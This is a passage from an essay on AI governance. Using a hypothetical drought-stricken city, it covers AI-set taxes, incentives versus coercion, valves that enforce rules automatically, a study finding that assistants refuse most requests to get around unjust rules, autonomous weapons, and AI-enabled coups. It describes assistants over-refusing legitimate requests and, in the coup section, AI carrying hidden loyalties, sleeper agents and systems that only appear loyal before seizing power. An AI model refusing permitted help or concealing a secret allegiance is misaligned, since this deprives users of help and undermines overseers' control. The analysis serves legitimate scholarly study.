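The Henan case became public because depositors who had not been near Zhengzhou knew that their red codes had nothing to do with infection, and they were already in touch with one another about the banks. A traveller who had been on a train with a sick passenger, and whose neighbours all had green codes, would have had no way to tell whether a red code was genuine.

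### Taxes and subsidies set by an AI

An AI governor might avoid some of these conflicts by paying people to comply, or by adjusting prices until enough of them did. Software already does a modest version of this on a stretch of Interstate 66 outside Washington, D.C., where since December 2017 it has changed the tolls every few minutes to keep traffic moving. In the first week, the toll for solo drivers reached $34.50 for about ten miles. No government is known to have let an AI set its tax rates, but researchers have experimented with the idea.

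The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce presented in 2020, simulated a small economy. Workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. A second program, the planner, set the tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue went back to the workers in equal shares. The workers learned by trial and error to do well under the current taxes, while the planner learned to change the taxes in response. The researchers scored the result as

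equality × productivity

where equality is 1 if everyone has the same income and 0 if one worker has it all. The planner's taxes scored 16% higher than those from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The simulated workers also discovered a form of tax avoidance. They alternated between years of high and low income, which lowered their average rate, and the planner still came out ahead. When the researchers tried an AI-designed tax on paid human participants in a simpler version of the game, it did about as well as the Saez formula on this score.

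Nobody in that economy could refuse to pay, because the program deducted the tax. The experiment is therefore about which taxes to set, and it assumes that they can be enforced. The researchers also chose how to score the planner, and a planner scored only on productivity would have set quite different taxes.

In a 2022 study called Democratic AI, DeepMind's Raphael Koster and colleagues examined who should choose the goal. Groups of four people played an investment game with unequal starting sums. Each player decided how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% and was then divided according to a rule. The researchers recorded how people played and voted under various rules, trained simulated players to imitate them, and then trained an AI to find the rule that would win the most votes. New participants played under that rule and a rival rule, then voted between them.

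A majority voted for the AI's rule over equal shares, over shares proportional to the amount each player contributed, and over shares proportional to the fraction of their own money each contributed. The rule mostly rewarded people for the fraction they gave, which helped players who started with little, and it returned almost nothing to those who gave less than about half. Participants also preferred it to the choices of human referees. The researchers warned that a system that maximises votes could let a majority exploit a minority, and wrote that their results were not an argument for government by AI.

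Later work is closer to problems like the drought. In a 2025 study, Koster and colleagues had an AI share out a common pool that shrank or grew depending on how much players gave back. The AI learned to give generously when the pool was full and sparingly when it was low, and to give less for a while to players who kept everything. Players ended up better off overall and more equal than under the rules it was compared with. The researchers then studied what the AI was doing and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand, and players preferred it.

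Another group, led by Seth Karten, replaced the simulated workers with language models in 2025. The models played up to 100 people with incomes and backgrounds drawn from US census data, and another model proposed the tax rates. Its taxes produced higher total welfare than the Saez formula. It is uncertain how far this result applies to real taxpayers, because the models may react to a tax differently from the people they imitate.

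### When an incentive becomes coercion

The drought city could offer 10 euros a month to every household that stays within its limit. If it also raised everyone's water bill by 10 euros a month, the offer would have the same effect as a 10-euro fine, even though it seems gentler. Households that complied would pay what they paid before, and the others would pay 10 euros more.

Robert Nozick drew the usual distinction between threats and offers in a 1969 essay on coercion. Refusing a threat leaves a person worse off than they would be in the normal course of events, while refusing an offer leaves them where they were. This distinction works well when everybody agrees on what is normal, but they would not agree about the water bill, because the city itself decides what the normal bill is.

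Friedrich Hayek thought that a seller who sets unwelcome terms does not usually coerce buyers, because they can go elsewhere. He made an exception for the owner of the only spring in an oasis. The settlers there have to accept the owner's conditions or leave their homes, so the owner has power over them even if every condition comes as an offer. The Interstate 66 toll is not coercive in this sense, since drivers could take another road, travel at a different time or share a car. A city that controls the only water supply is much more like the owner of the spring.

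Two US Supreme Court rulings give a rough idea of when a financial condition becomes coercion. In 1987 the court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states that did not raise the drinking age to 21. For South Dakota this was less than half a percent of the state budget. In 2012 the court did not let Congress threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid funding, over 10% of an average state's budget, if they refused to extend the programme to more people. Chief Justice John Roberts called that threat "a gun to the head". The same comparison fits households. A credit of 10 euros a month means little to a household with 4,000 euros coming in, but a tenant with an income of 1,100 euros would hardly have a choice if the city made a 600-euro housing benefit depend on water use.

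An incentive becomes coercion when a person can't live tolerably without the thing on offer and can't get it anywhere else. One objection is that this standard makes much of ordinary government coercive, including the rule that unemployed people must look for work to receive benefits. That may be true, but it doesn't make all these rules wrong. The authority needs the same justification for the condition as for a fine, even if it calls the measure a reward.

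If an AI could set a separate incentive for each household and looked for the cheapest way to save water, it would pay families who will give up their baths for 2 euros rather than a swimming pool owner who wants more than 40. Most of those families would be short of money, so the poorest districts would end up with the least water, even though each family had accepted its offer freely, in the ordinary sense. The same AI might also offer a faster medical appointment in return for saving water, much as Russia tied driving licences to the draft. Both scenarios are conjectures, but neither would need any technology beyond a good model of what people will accept.

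### Who controls a reward

Unlike fines and cut-offs, rewards can be refused by the household itself, at least while it can live without them. If half the city ignored the 10-euro credit, the AI would have to raise it or try something else. Once people need the credit to pay the rent, they lose that power. In either case, officials would have little chance to refuse to pay it out, since no one has to deliver the money by hand.

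The city could switch off the AI and keep the last set of prices while it worked out new ones. Staff could also keep applying Koster and colleagues' simple rule with a spreadsheet. But they could not maintain by hand a separate price for each of a million households that changed every day. The city would have to return to a single price, and some families would suddenly lose money they had come to rely on.

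The main weakness of such subsidies is that they are hard to contest, because people rarely notice that they did not receive an offer, as they would notice money missing from their account. If the AI paid one family 2 euros and its neighbour 8 for the same saving, the first family would have no reason to complain until the two compared bills. A published rate would let them see the difference immediately. It would also let people judge whether the subsidy was saving water, if someone other than the AI measured the reservoir.

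## Rules built into systems so that they cannot be broken

Fines, blocked accounts and visits from officials usually let a household exceed its water limit first and face the consequences later. The city could prevent this by fitting every home's supply pipe with a motorised valve that closes once the household has used 300 litres and opens again at midnight. This is pre-emptive enforcement, which means designing a system so that people can't break a rule, instead of punishing them afterwards.

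To deter the pool owner with fines, the city has to set them high enough, catch the violation and collect the money. A valve limits the owner to 300 litres no matter how much the pool is worth to them.

The valve also stops people from ignoring a mistaken limit. The family of eight, still on a couple's limit, would have 37.5 litres per person. Their tap might run dry before lunch, and the city could not make up for that later. If the city fined them instead, they could use the water they needed, pay 42 euros and perhaps get the money back.

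Milder versions of the valve already exist. In 2022 the Las Virgenes Municipal Water District, near Los Angeles, began fitting flow restrictors to the pipes of customers who kept exceeding their water budgets. A restricted house still had water for drinking and washing, but not enough to run lawn sprinklers.

### Three ways to build in a rule

*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) describes three forms of pre-emptive governance. One is to remove the forbidden option, as the valve does. Meta did this in its virtual world, Horizon, by adding a boundary that stops avatars from getting close enough to grope one another, instead of telling users not to.

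Another way to build a rule into a system is to offer only options that comply with it. Marriage law partly works this way, because it creates a status and sets out who can have it. The city could do the same by letting residents water their gardens only in time slots booked through an app, and offering no slots in the afternoon.

The last form is what the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls hypernudging, which is steering that adapts to each person as it learns how they react. An AI might find that one family takes shorter showers when the app shows how little the neighbours use, and that another does so only when the pressure drops. Unlike the valve, this leaves disobedience possible, and a stubborn household could still use 900 litres. (A later section covers persuasion.)

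How completely an authority can prevent something depends largely on what people are trying to do. The philosopher Renée Jørgensen makes this point in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* (2023), a reply to Lazar. Some options, such as being married or having credit, exist only because a law or system provides for them, and an authority can remove them by ceasing to do so. Until well into the 1880s, married women in the United States could not have their own bank accounts. No prohibition was necessary, because the law treated a wife as part of her husband's legal person.

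Other actions, such as speaking or selling things, serve many purposes, so it is hard to block one use without blocking the rest. When Chinese censors suppressed criticism in 2022, protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and people online wrote long posts repeating the characters for "good" and "correct".

Water use is closer to speech in this respect, because a determined household can fill tanks, dig a well or run a hose from next door. An AI governor would have much firmer control over building permits and driving licences, because only the authority can issue them.

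### Pre-Emptopolis

Lazar imagines a society, Pre-Emptopolis, where this kind of enforcement is complete and people follow the rules because they can't do anything else. Most people there spend most of their time inside a single set of connected computer systems, like the most ambitious plans for a virtual world. If someone tries to hit another person, the blow does not happen. Nobody can steal virtual property. Software checks every message and stops any that break the designers' norms.

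Political philosophers have mostly understood authority as a right to make laws and coerce people, often matched by a duty to obey. Lazar uses Pre-Emptopolis to argue that this account is incomplete. Its residents have no duty to obey because they can't disobey, and its designers never need to coerce them. On the usual account, there would be no point in asking whether the designers have authority. But the question matters because they decide what everyone can do and say. Lazar thinks it would still matter if the designers were dead and only the software remained, which is close to the case of an AI governor.

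Lazar concludes that the basic idea is a right to govern, and that people's matching duty is not to resist or interfere with whoever holds it. (A later section discusses whether an AI could hold that right.) The claim about the duty seems less secure than the rest. Like a duty to obey, a duty not to resist makes sense only for people who could break it, and Lazar writes that the residents could resist inside the system only if their rulers allowed it. Unless they could still attack the servers from outside, the duty not to resist would be as empty as the duty to obey. The question of who may decide remains in either case, because it is about what the designers do.

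The valve has a similar effect on a smaller scale. A household that stops at 300 litres because the tap has run dry hasn't obeyed the limit, so the council can't treat perfect compliance as a sign that residents accept it. With fines, if the share of households exceeding the limit rose from 5% to 40% after the council cut it to 200 litres, that would suggest fewer residents accepted it. Lazar argues that people who could resist an authority and choose not to are giving it at least minimal endorsement, and the valve would remove that evidence.

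### What is lost when nobody can disobey

Perfect enforcement is a regime in which the authority detects and penalises nearly every violation or makes violations impossible. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain warned about it in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008), which focused on phones, video recorders and other devices that their makers could change remotely after selling them. Kolt expects that AI agents working at superhuman speed and scale could, for the first time, make perfect enforcement possible for law in general.

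Kolt sees a central risk in the loss of civil disobedience, in which people openly break a law to persuade others that it is wrong. If the city relied on fines, a hundred households could water a public garden in front of television cameras and ask to be fined. If valves shut off the water instead, they could not break the rule and could only film a dry tap. Lazar adds that people who turn up in person, at some risk, show others that they are committed, and that the trust this creates is much harder to build online.

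Laws also change because people break them and then defend themselves in court. In 1961 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives, largely because the state hardly ever enforced it. Estelle Griswold and Lee Buxton then opened a birth control clinic in the state. The police arrested them, and a court fined them 100 dollars each. They appealed, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down the ban. If software had blocked every attempt to supply contraceptives, they would have had no conviction to appeal.

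Courts could make up for some of this loss. A household with a closed valve has suffered a concrete harm, and a court could let it sue on that basis, although the household would have no water during the case.

Built-in rules are also easier to hide than laws. A law against filling swimming pools can't change people's behaviour unless they have heard of it, so a government has to publish it, and people can then object. Lazar calls this an accidental virtue of law because it comes from how law works, not from any effort by the government to be open. A valve that limits water use works just as well if nobody knows the limit. Zittrain describes how Chinese regulators made unwanted web pages fail to load, knowing that most people would visit another site instead of looking for a way around the block. Similarly, a family whose water pressure drops every evening may blame the pipes without realising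 that a rule is limiting their supply.

Jørgensen disagrees with Lazar about where this virtue comes from. Laws that govern by omission don't have to be public either, as the example of married women's bank accounts shows, and people they don't affect may never notice them. This weakens the contrast between law and software, but it doesn't make a hidden water limit any better.

One of Zittrain's other reasons against perfect enforcement is that designers can mistranslate a rule, and the system then enforces the mistake just as thoroughly. A US-sponsored service that helped Iranians get around their government's internet filter also tried to block pornography by rejecting every web address whose domain name contained "ass". This blocked usembassy.state.gov, the State Department's site for its embassies.

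Perfect enforcement also leaves no room for mercy. The law professor Meir Dan-Cohen distinguishes rules that tell people how to behave from rules that tell judges what to do with people who break them. This separation lets a state announce a strict limit and still quietly forgive someone who had a good excuse. When a valve enforces the limit, there is no later stage at which anyone could hear the excuse.

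Some violations also turn out to be useful. The entertainment industry at first opposed the video recorder but later earned a great deal from video rental, which it had not foreseen. It would not have discovered this source of income if the law had kept the machines off the market.

Whether people enforce a rule is some evidence of whether they support it. Zittrain compares a smoking ban enforced by proprietors with one enforced by smoke detectors wired to a central office. Proprietors who enforce the ban are at least willing to go along with it, while the detectors would work the same way even if everybody hated the ban.

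### What can be said for the valve

These arguments are strongest for unjust laws, and much weaker for rules that protect other people. Zittrain accepts that few would defend the freedom to commit murder, and that it would be a good candidate for prevention by design, if that were possible. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that most lawbreaking is self-interested behaviour that shifts costs onto others, such as fraud, theft and bribery, rather than civil disobedience. The owner of the swimming pool isn't protesting. With valves, the households that comply would no longer have to use less water to make up for the pool.

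The valve also punishes nobody. It creates no debts, criminal records or court cases, and households that the detector wrongly flags would not receive fines. But households with the wrong limit or a faulty meter would still lose water.

Human enforcement is often unfair as well. An inspector can overlook a friend's pool, and police can stop some drivers more often than others. The legal scholars Neal Katyal, Elizabeth Joh and Edward Cheng have argued for more regulation through design because it is less discriminatory or more effective, according to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2010). Zittrain, despite his wider objections, agrees that traffic-light cameras might be fairer than police officers, since a driver can't get special treatment because of race, wealth or gender.

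This argument works only if the rule is the same for everyone. Software can set a separate limit for each household, and Lazar doubts that consistency would mean anything in a system that treats every person differently. If the AI gave one family 280 litres and its neighbour 310, it could enforce both limits perfectly and the neighbours could still have good reason to complain.

Door locks, ticket barriers and speed bumps have long prevented violations without anyone calling them tyrannical. But a lock or speed bump is expensive to change, and its owner can't adjust it for each person who meets it, whereas a device connected to a network has neither limit.

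In 2006 a Texas jury found that the satellite television company EchoStar had infringed patents held by TiVo, which made video recorders. The judge ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes, including millions already in people's homes. The order was on hold during an appeal when Zittrain wrote about it. The order was feasible only because the boxes regularly contacted the company for updates. A city with networked valves could similarly cut the limit overnight for every household or for just one.

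### An emergency nobody foresaw

Suppose a grass fire reaches a household's garden fence at ten in the evening, after the household has used its 300 litres. If the city relied on fines, the household would turn on the hose and dispute the 42-euro fine in the morning. With the valve, it would have no water until midnight. The AI could, and probably should, open the valves near any reported fire, but the family may see the flames before anyone reports them, and no designer can list every such case in advance.

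In other emergencies, the valve works better than fines. If a water main bursts and the hospital's supply starts to fail, the city can cut every home to 100 litres within a minute. With fines, it would have to announce the new limit and hope that people heard about it in time. The valve does better when the authority can see the emergency and the household can't, and worse when only the household can see it.

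An override button would deal with most cases like the fire. Pressing it would release another 200 litres and send a record to the city, and the household would have to explain itself afterwards. Some people would use it to fill their pools, but if one household in twenty pressed it every day, they would use an extra 10 million litres, about 3% of the city's total of 300 million. Without valves, the same share of households used an extra 30 million.

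The button would make enforcement imperfect. The city would again need people to hear excuses and impose penalties, and would face the problems with officials and fines described in earlier sections. But it would have to do this for at most 50,000 households a day, and the family at the fence could put out the fire.

### AI assistants that decline to help

A rule can also become hard to break because the software that people rely on won't help them break it. Companies train AI assistants to refuse harmful requests, and Lazar sees this as a way of governing users. The companies choose the principles, but the model does much of the interpreting, so in Lazar's view the model exercises power too.

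Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, studied what assistants do when the rule is a bad one. They used one of Google's models to write 1,290 short requests for help in getting around a rule. Some of the rules were sound, as a control. The rest had no claim to obedience, for one of four reasons: the authority had no right to impose the rule, its content was indefensible, someone was applying it unfairly, or the person had a good reason for an exception. The authorities included national governments, landlords, schools and online platforms. They used an automated check to reject cases in which a reasonable person might defend the rule.

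The researchers sent the requests to 18 configurations of AI models from seven families. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then judged whether each reply gave the person usable help and whether it addressed the reasons for thinking the rule no longer deserved obedience.

The models did not help in 75.4% of the 19,430 replies about bad rules. They seriously discussed the possible defect in 57.5% of these replies, and in more than half of the refusals. The danger of the information explains only part of the result, because the models declined 59.6% of the time even when a helpful answer required no dangerous knowledge. They helped with only 4.2% of the requests about sound rules, so they distinguished between good and bad rules to some extent.

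The study used synthetic requests, and another model judged the replies. Two human reviewers checked 200 of its judgements and agreed closely with it about whether a reply helped. They agreed with it less about whether a reply engaged with the defect, and found that it classed too many replies as doing so, so the 57.5% is probably too high. The study also counted a reply as a refusal if it offered sympathy or pointed to a legal remedy without doing what the person had asked. Some people would think such a reply was right, at least where the remedy might work.

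The researchers do not conclude that assistants should simply help more. xAI's Grok-4 was the most helpful, assisting with 58% of requests about bad rules, but it also assisted with 33.5% of requests about sound ones. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help getting around a rule, and the rule is bad in 100 cases. Grok-4 would then help 58 people get around bad rules and about 300 get around sound ones. At the average rates for all the models, the figures would be 25 and 38. The real share of requests that involve bad rules is unknown, but it may be low if *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* is right about why most people break the law.

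The opposite policy, never helping anyone break a rule, also has drawbacks. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which Kolt wrote with Nicholas Caputo and others, notes that breaking the law can sometimes be morally desirable and warns that AI systems that never resist the law would create new and perhaps harder problems. An assistant therefore has to judge the rule itself, and *Blind Refusal* suggests that the models of early 2026 could often discuss a rule's defects but seldom acted on them.

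An assistant's refusal enforces little at present, because the person can search the web, ask a friend or try another model. It would enforce far more if people had to use an assistant to hire a plumber, buy a pump or contact the water office. Lazar thinks assistants could become such intermediaries between people and all their digital technology. An assistant that refused to order a water tank might then limit a household almost as effectively as the valve.

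### Who could open a closed valve

Once the valves are in place, the limit takes effect each day without anyone's cooperation. Engineers and plumbers can refuse to design or fit them, but they would have to refuse before anyone knew how the city would use the valves. The manufacturer may also be able to object later. Zittrain reports that the FBI used a car's built-in assistance system to listen to the people inside, and that the public knows this only because the manufacturer formally objected.

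Switching off the AI might not withdraw the rule. If each household's water valve stores the last limit it received, it will keep closing at 300 litres after the drought has ended. If plumbers had to reset the valves by hand and each could visit 20 homes a day, a team of 500 would need 100 working days to reach a million households. The city could choose valves that open when they lose their signal, but a household could then get unlimited water by blocking the signal.

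A household can contest the limit in time only if the design allows it, because an appeal that starts when the water stops comes too late for that day. The override button makes this possible, and a restrictor that always leaves some flow does so to a lesser degree.

Residents can check a valve fairly easily by reading their meters and seeing whether the water stops at 300 litres. They can't tell whether their neighbours have the same limit unless the city publishes it, and adaptive steering is even harder to detect. People can also learn from others who have met the same rule. Pattison and colleagues observe that much practical knowledge about dealing with unjust or absurd rules has built up in public forums, where the answer to one person's question helps others. If people take such questions to assistants instead, the forums will stop growing, and a family with the wrong limit will find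 it harder to learn how others got theirs corrected.

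## Physical force by machines

A resident can saw through the pipe ahead of the valve, and a farmer can tap the water main at night to fill a tanker. If fines and warnings fail, the city can only stop them physically. Except with traps and landmines, that has always required people on the spot. A guard at the main might shoot, but might also know the farmer, lose their nerve, or decide that a tanker of water isn't worth a life. If the AI governor could send an armed machine instead, carrying out its order would not depend on anyone who could refuse.

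### Remote-controlled and autonomous machines

With a remote-controlled machine, a person watches through a camera and decides whether to use force, as a guard on the spot would. The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the department's policy, contrasts autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, such as today's precision-guided weapons. A person still decides to use an autonomous weapon, but does so earlier and in general terms. Whoever activates it approves a place, a period and a kind of target, without seeing the person it will attack.

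Police robots are mostly remote-controlled. In July 2016, Dallas police steered a robot carrying explosives towards a gunman who had killed five officers, then detonated the explosives. In November 2022, San Francisco's board of supervisors voted to let police kill with robots in extreme cases, but reversed the decision a week later after protests. Police far more often use drones to observe. Chula Vista, California, has sent drones to emergency calls since 2018 so that officers can see a scene before they reach it.

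Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Operators can carry out these strikes from a distance, but jamming can cut the radio link, which War on the Rocks gives as a reason armies need weapons that can keep operating without a human operator. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not widely.

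A remote operator may also have less control than it seems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the weapon now includes both the drone and the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. An operator with ten seconds to approve a target the software has already selected is in much the same position as the inspector with 12 minutes per case, but has even less time. The US military expects to move further in this direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes targeting doctrine from April 2026 that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a human initiates them. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

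Today's machines are much better at killing people than at arresting them. A drone can follow the farmer, broadcast a warning or drop a grenade, but it can't restrain the farmer, search the truck or carry an injured person to an ambulance. Legged robots can climb stairs and open doors, but police forces do not seem to have one that can hold a struggling person without causing injury. A small drone also has to land after about half an hour. Machine force is therefore a poor way to enforce most mandates, since few people would want the city to kill anyone over water, but it would suit a ruler who only needs to keep a crowd away from a building.

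### How machines could replace a ruler's supporters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize a state. It starts from the old point that rulers depend on their staff, and adds that mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The refusals in Seoul in 2024 and the research on defection support this premise well.

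The next premise is a prediction that AI will be able to replace these people, by surpassing the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, planning and hacking, and by controlling robots good enough to stand in for soldiers. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs 18 dollars an hour to run and could cost less than 1 dollar once mass-produced, but acknowledges that robots need significant progress before they can match people at all tasks. A coup would not require replacing the whole army. In the past, a few battalions, perhaps two or three thousand soldiers, have been enough when they could keep the rest from intervening.

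The replacements also have to obey the wrong person, which could come about openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival power leads a military to buy robots in a hurry. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that they obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order.

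Secret loyalty would more likely begin inside an AI company. A chief executive whose AI systems had taken over research from employees could order those systems to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which would build it into the one after. Eventually an army might buy weapons that these systems had designed. Researchers have already made "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought conceded in 2025 that this kind of deception was basic and easy to discover, and that building it into a prominent system unnoticed would be very difficult. It expects that to change as AI takes over AI research, partly because fewer employees would be around to notice.

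Even if an army's machines were loyal, someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else could take them over, especially if most of them ran the same software. A company with automated factories could also build a robot force in secret.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but each step after the first is a forecast. The premise about loyalty may be the hardest to satisfy, because the plotter has to be sure that the machines will obey during an event nobody could rehearse, and developers cannot promise that about any current model. Davidson and colleagues accept that someone might stage a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal, hold power for a while, and then lose it to the machines.

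### Whose order it is

In nearly all of these scenarios, a person commands the force and AI replaces the troops. An AI governor that commanded force itself would be a different problem because, as the first section explains, removing the mayor would not recall the drones. A court could question only the people who installed the system.

The mayor could also have the authority to approve attacks while the AI finds the suspects, writes the threat assessment and proposes an attack, leaving the mayor a minute to decide. One sign of who is really in command would be whether the mayor had ever rejected a proposal and, if so, whether the drones had stayed on the ground.

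### Repairs, caution and rivals

Machines reduce the number of people whose cooperation matters, but they don't reduce it to zero. People still have to charge them, repair them and make their parts, and those people could strike, which is one objection to the coup argument. Suppose the city has 200 drones that fly for half an hour and then charge for an hour, so about 67 are in the air at any time. Keeping 67 guards at their posts around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take 201 people. If ten technicians per shift can keep the drones flying, the city depends on 30 people instead, and it could pay them very well.

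Supply also matters more for staying in power than for taking it. The parliament in Seoul had only a few hours to act, too little time for a shortage of spare parts to stop a robot force. A long occupation would be harder to supply. The US Army plans to have robots do some of this work, and its list of systems to field by fiscal 2028 includes autonomous resupply boats and combat vehicles, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). People would still run the mines, power stations and chip factories. Forethought argues that AI would eventually replace those workers too, which may be true but puts the full danger much further off.

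A second reason for doubt is that militaries are cautious about weapons they can't predict. Forethought agrees, but expects competition between countries to overcome the caution. The evidence from the United States is mixed. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, has said that people need confidence that AI will deliver violence only where they intend it. But KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that congressional auditors surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, some projects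 were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo and are not binding. Still, the findings suggest that caution is not the Pentagon's first concern.

Rival institutions would also have AI. If parliament, the courts, the opposition and several companies all had systems about as good as the plotter's, they could use them to look for hidden loyalties, patch the software that a hacker would attack and expose the plan. Forethought accepts that a coup would be hard under those conditions, but worries that they won't last, because rising costs, secrecy and AI that speeds up AI research could leave one project, or a few people inside it, far ahead. It therefore recommends that militaries develop their systems with AI from several independent providers. Even if no project pulled far ahead, a parliament's AI might be excellent at detecting plots and drafting legal opinions, but those skills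 would not physically stop an attacking drone.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Replacing soldiers with machines would remove people who might refuse an order, so some lawyers propose designing the machines to refuse illegal ones. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". A law-following AI would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, so it should reject an order to drag lawmakers out of a chamber where they were lawfully voting.

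Earlier schemes mostly had programmers translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI systems can now read laws in ordinary language, so they could find the relevant statute, notice when it changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues would also place legal duties on the AI itself. They argue that making its owner pay for harm afterwards works poorly in government because immunity rules often protect officials and the state.

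An AI that refuses orders it judges illegal would have only one of the reasons that lead soldiers to refuse. The Serbian officer who would not fire on protesters in 2000 was thinking of the officer's own children rather than the law. Machines running the same model would also tend to obey or refuse together. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has a 5% chance of refusing an order to clear a parliament. If they decide independently, about 50 will refuse, and at least one almost certainly will. If 1,000 robots run the same model, and there is a 5% chance that the model judges the order illegal, there is a 95% chance that every robot obeys. Real soldiers influence one another, so they fall somewhere in between. The robots' uniformity would be a great advantage if the model judged such orders correctly nearly every time, because no commander could find a more willing unit.

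Somebody has to decide what law the machines follow. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* lists the choices that designers face, including which country's law applies, which areas of law count, which method of interpretation to use and how certain compliance has to be. It also raises the question of whether legislators, courts, developers or users should determine the jurisdiction. During a coup, these questions need answers within hours. When President Yoon declared martial law, he claimed to be acting legally, and the Constitutional Court ruled four months later. Forethought adds that a leader with a capable AI adviser could write legal justifications to persuade the machines. As a fallback, the machines could refuse to use force against a parliament or a court until a judge approved it. If armed attackers really were inside the building, waiting for approval would delay the response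 and perhaps lead to deaths.

Requiring machines to obey the law doesn't protect people when the law itself is bad. In Iran, a law-following drone could help punish women for not wearing the headscarves the law requires. For this sort of reason, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues call legal compliance a "lower bound", and they argue that much of the law's authority over AI comes from the democratic process behind it. By that standard, a machine would have little obligation to obey a dictatorship's laws. But the machine or its designer would then have to judge which governments are democratic enough to obey, which is a large power to give to either.

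Rulers can also change the law first, so that their orders are legal. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws that departed from the constitution. The act received the two-thirds majority it needed, with the Communist deputies in prison or in hiding and stormtroopers in the hall. A machine that checked only the vote count would have enforced the laws the cabinet then made. If it had also checked whether the deputies could attend and vote freely, it would have had grounds to refuse, but that check requires examining politics as well as legal texts. Forethought notes that some steps towards a coup, such as inserting a secret loyalty into an AI, may not be illegal and need rules of their own.

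Governments might not let companies supply AI systems that refuse some uses. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic asked for contractual assurances that the US military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or to monitor Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use the models in any way it deemed lawful, and the dispute went to court. In June 2026, President Trump ordered national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Council on Foreign Relations)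 interprets the memorandum as requiring agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology.

The government has a serious argument, since a company that could switch off an army would hold power that nobody elected it to hold. The memorandum also requires military AI to operate within the law, so it does not rule out machines that refuse illegal orders. But the machines could refuse only if the government had approved that ability, and a president planning a coup would be in charge of the officials who approve it.

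### Rules in late 2026

On 21 November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members, agreed in Geneva to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years. Government experts will write it and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The convention works by consensus, so any one member can block the result.

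Even a strong agreement might do little for the farmer at the water main. The convention deals with armed conflict, and since a 2001 amendment it has expressly excluded riots and other internal disturbances. Unless the new agreement goes further, a state could accept strict limits on its army's drones without accepting any on its police drones.

American policy rests on Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As War on the Rocks explains, this does not require a human to approve each attack, although many people believe it does. For some autonomous weapons, senior officials must conduct two additional reviews, one before the weapon enters the purchasing process and one before troops use it. Trump's June memorandum gave the department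 90 days to update the directive, but no new version seems to have been made public by early December.

A Senate committee has drafted firmer rules, though they are not law. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene or shut them down, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It would require the Pentagon's testing office to check that autonomous weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

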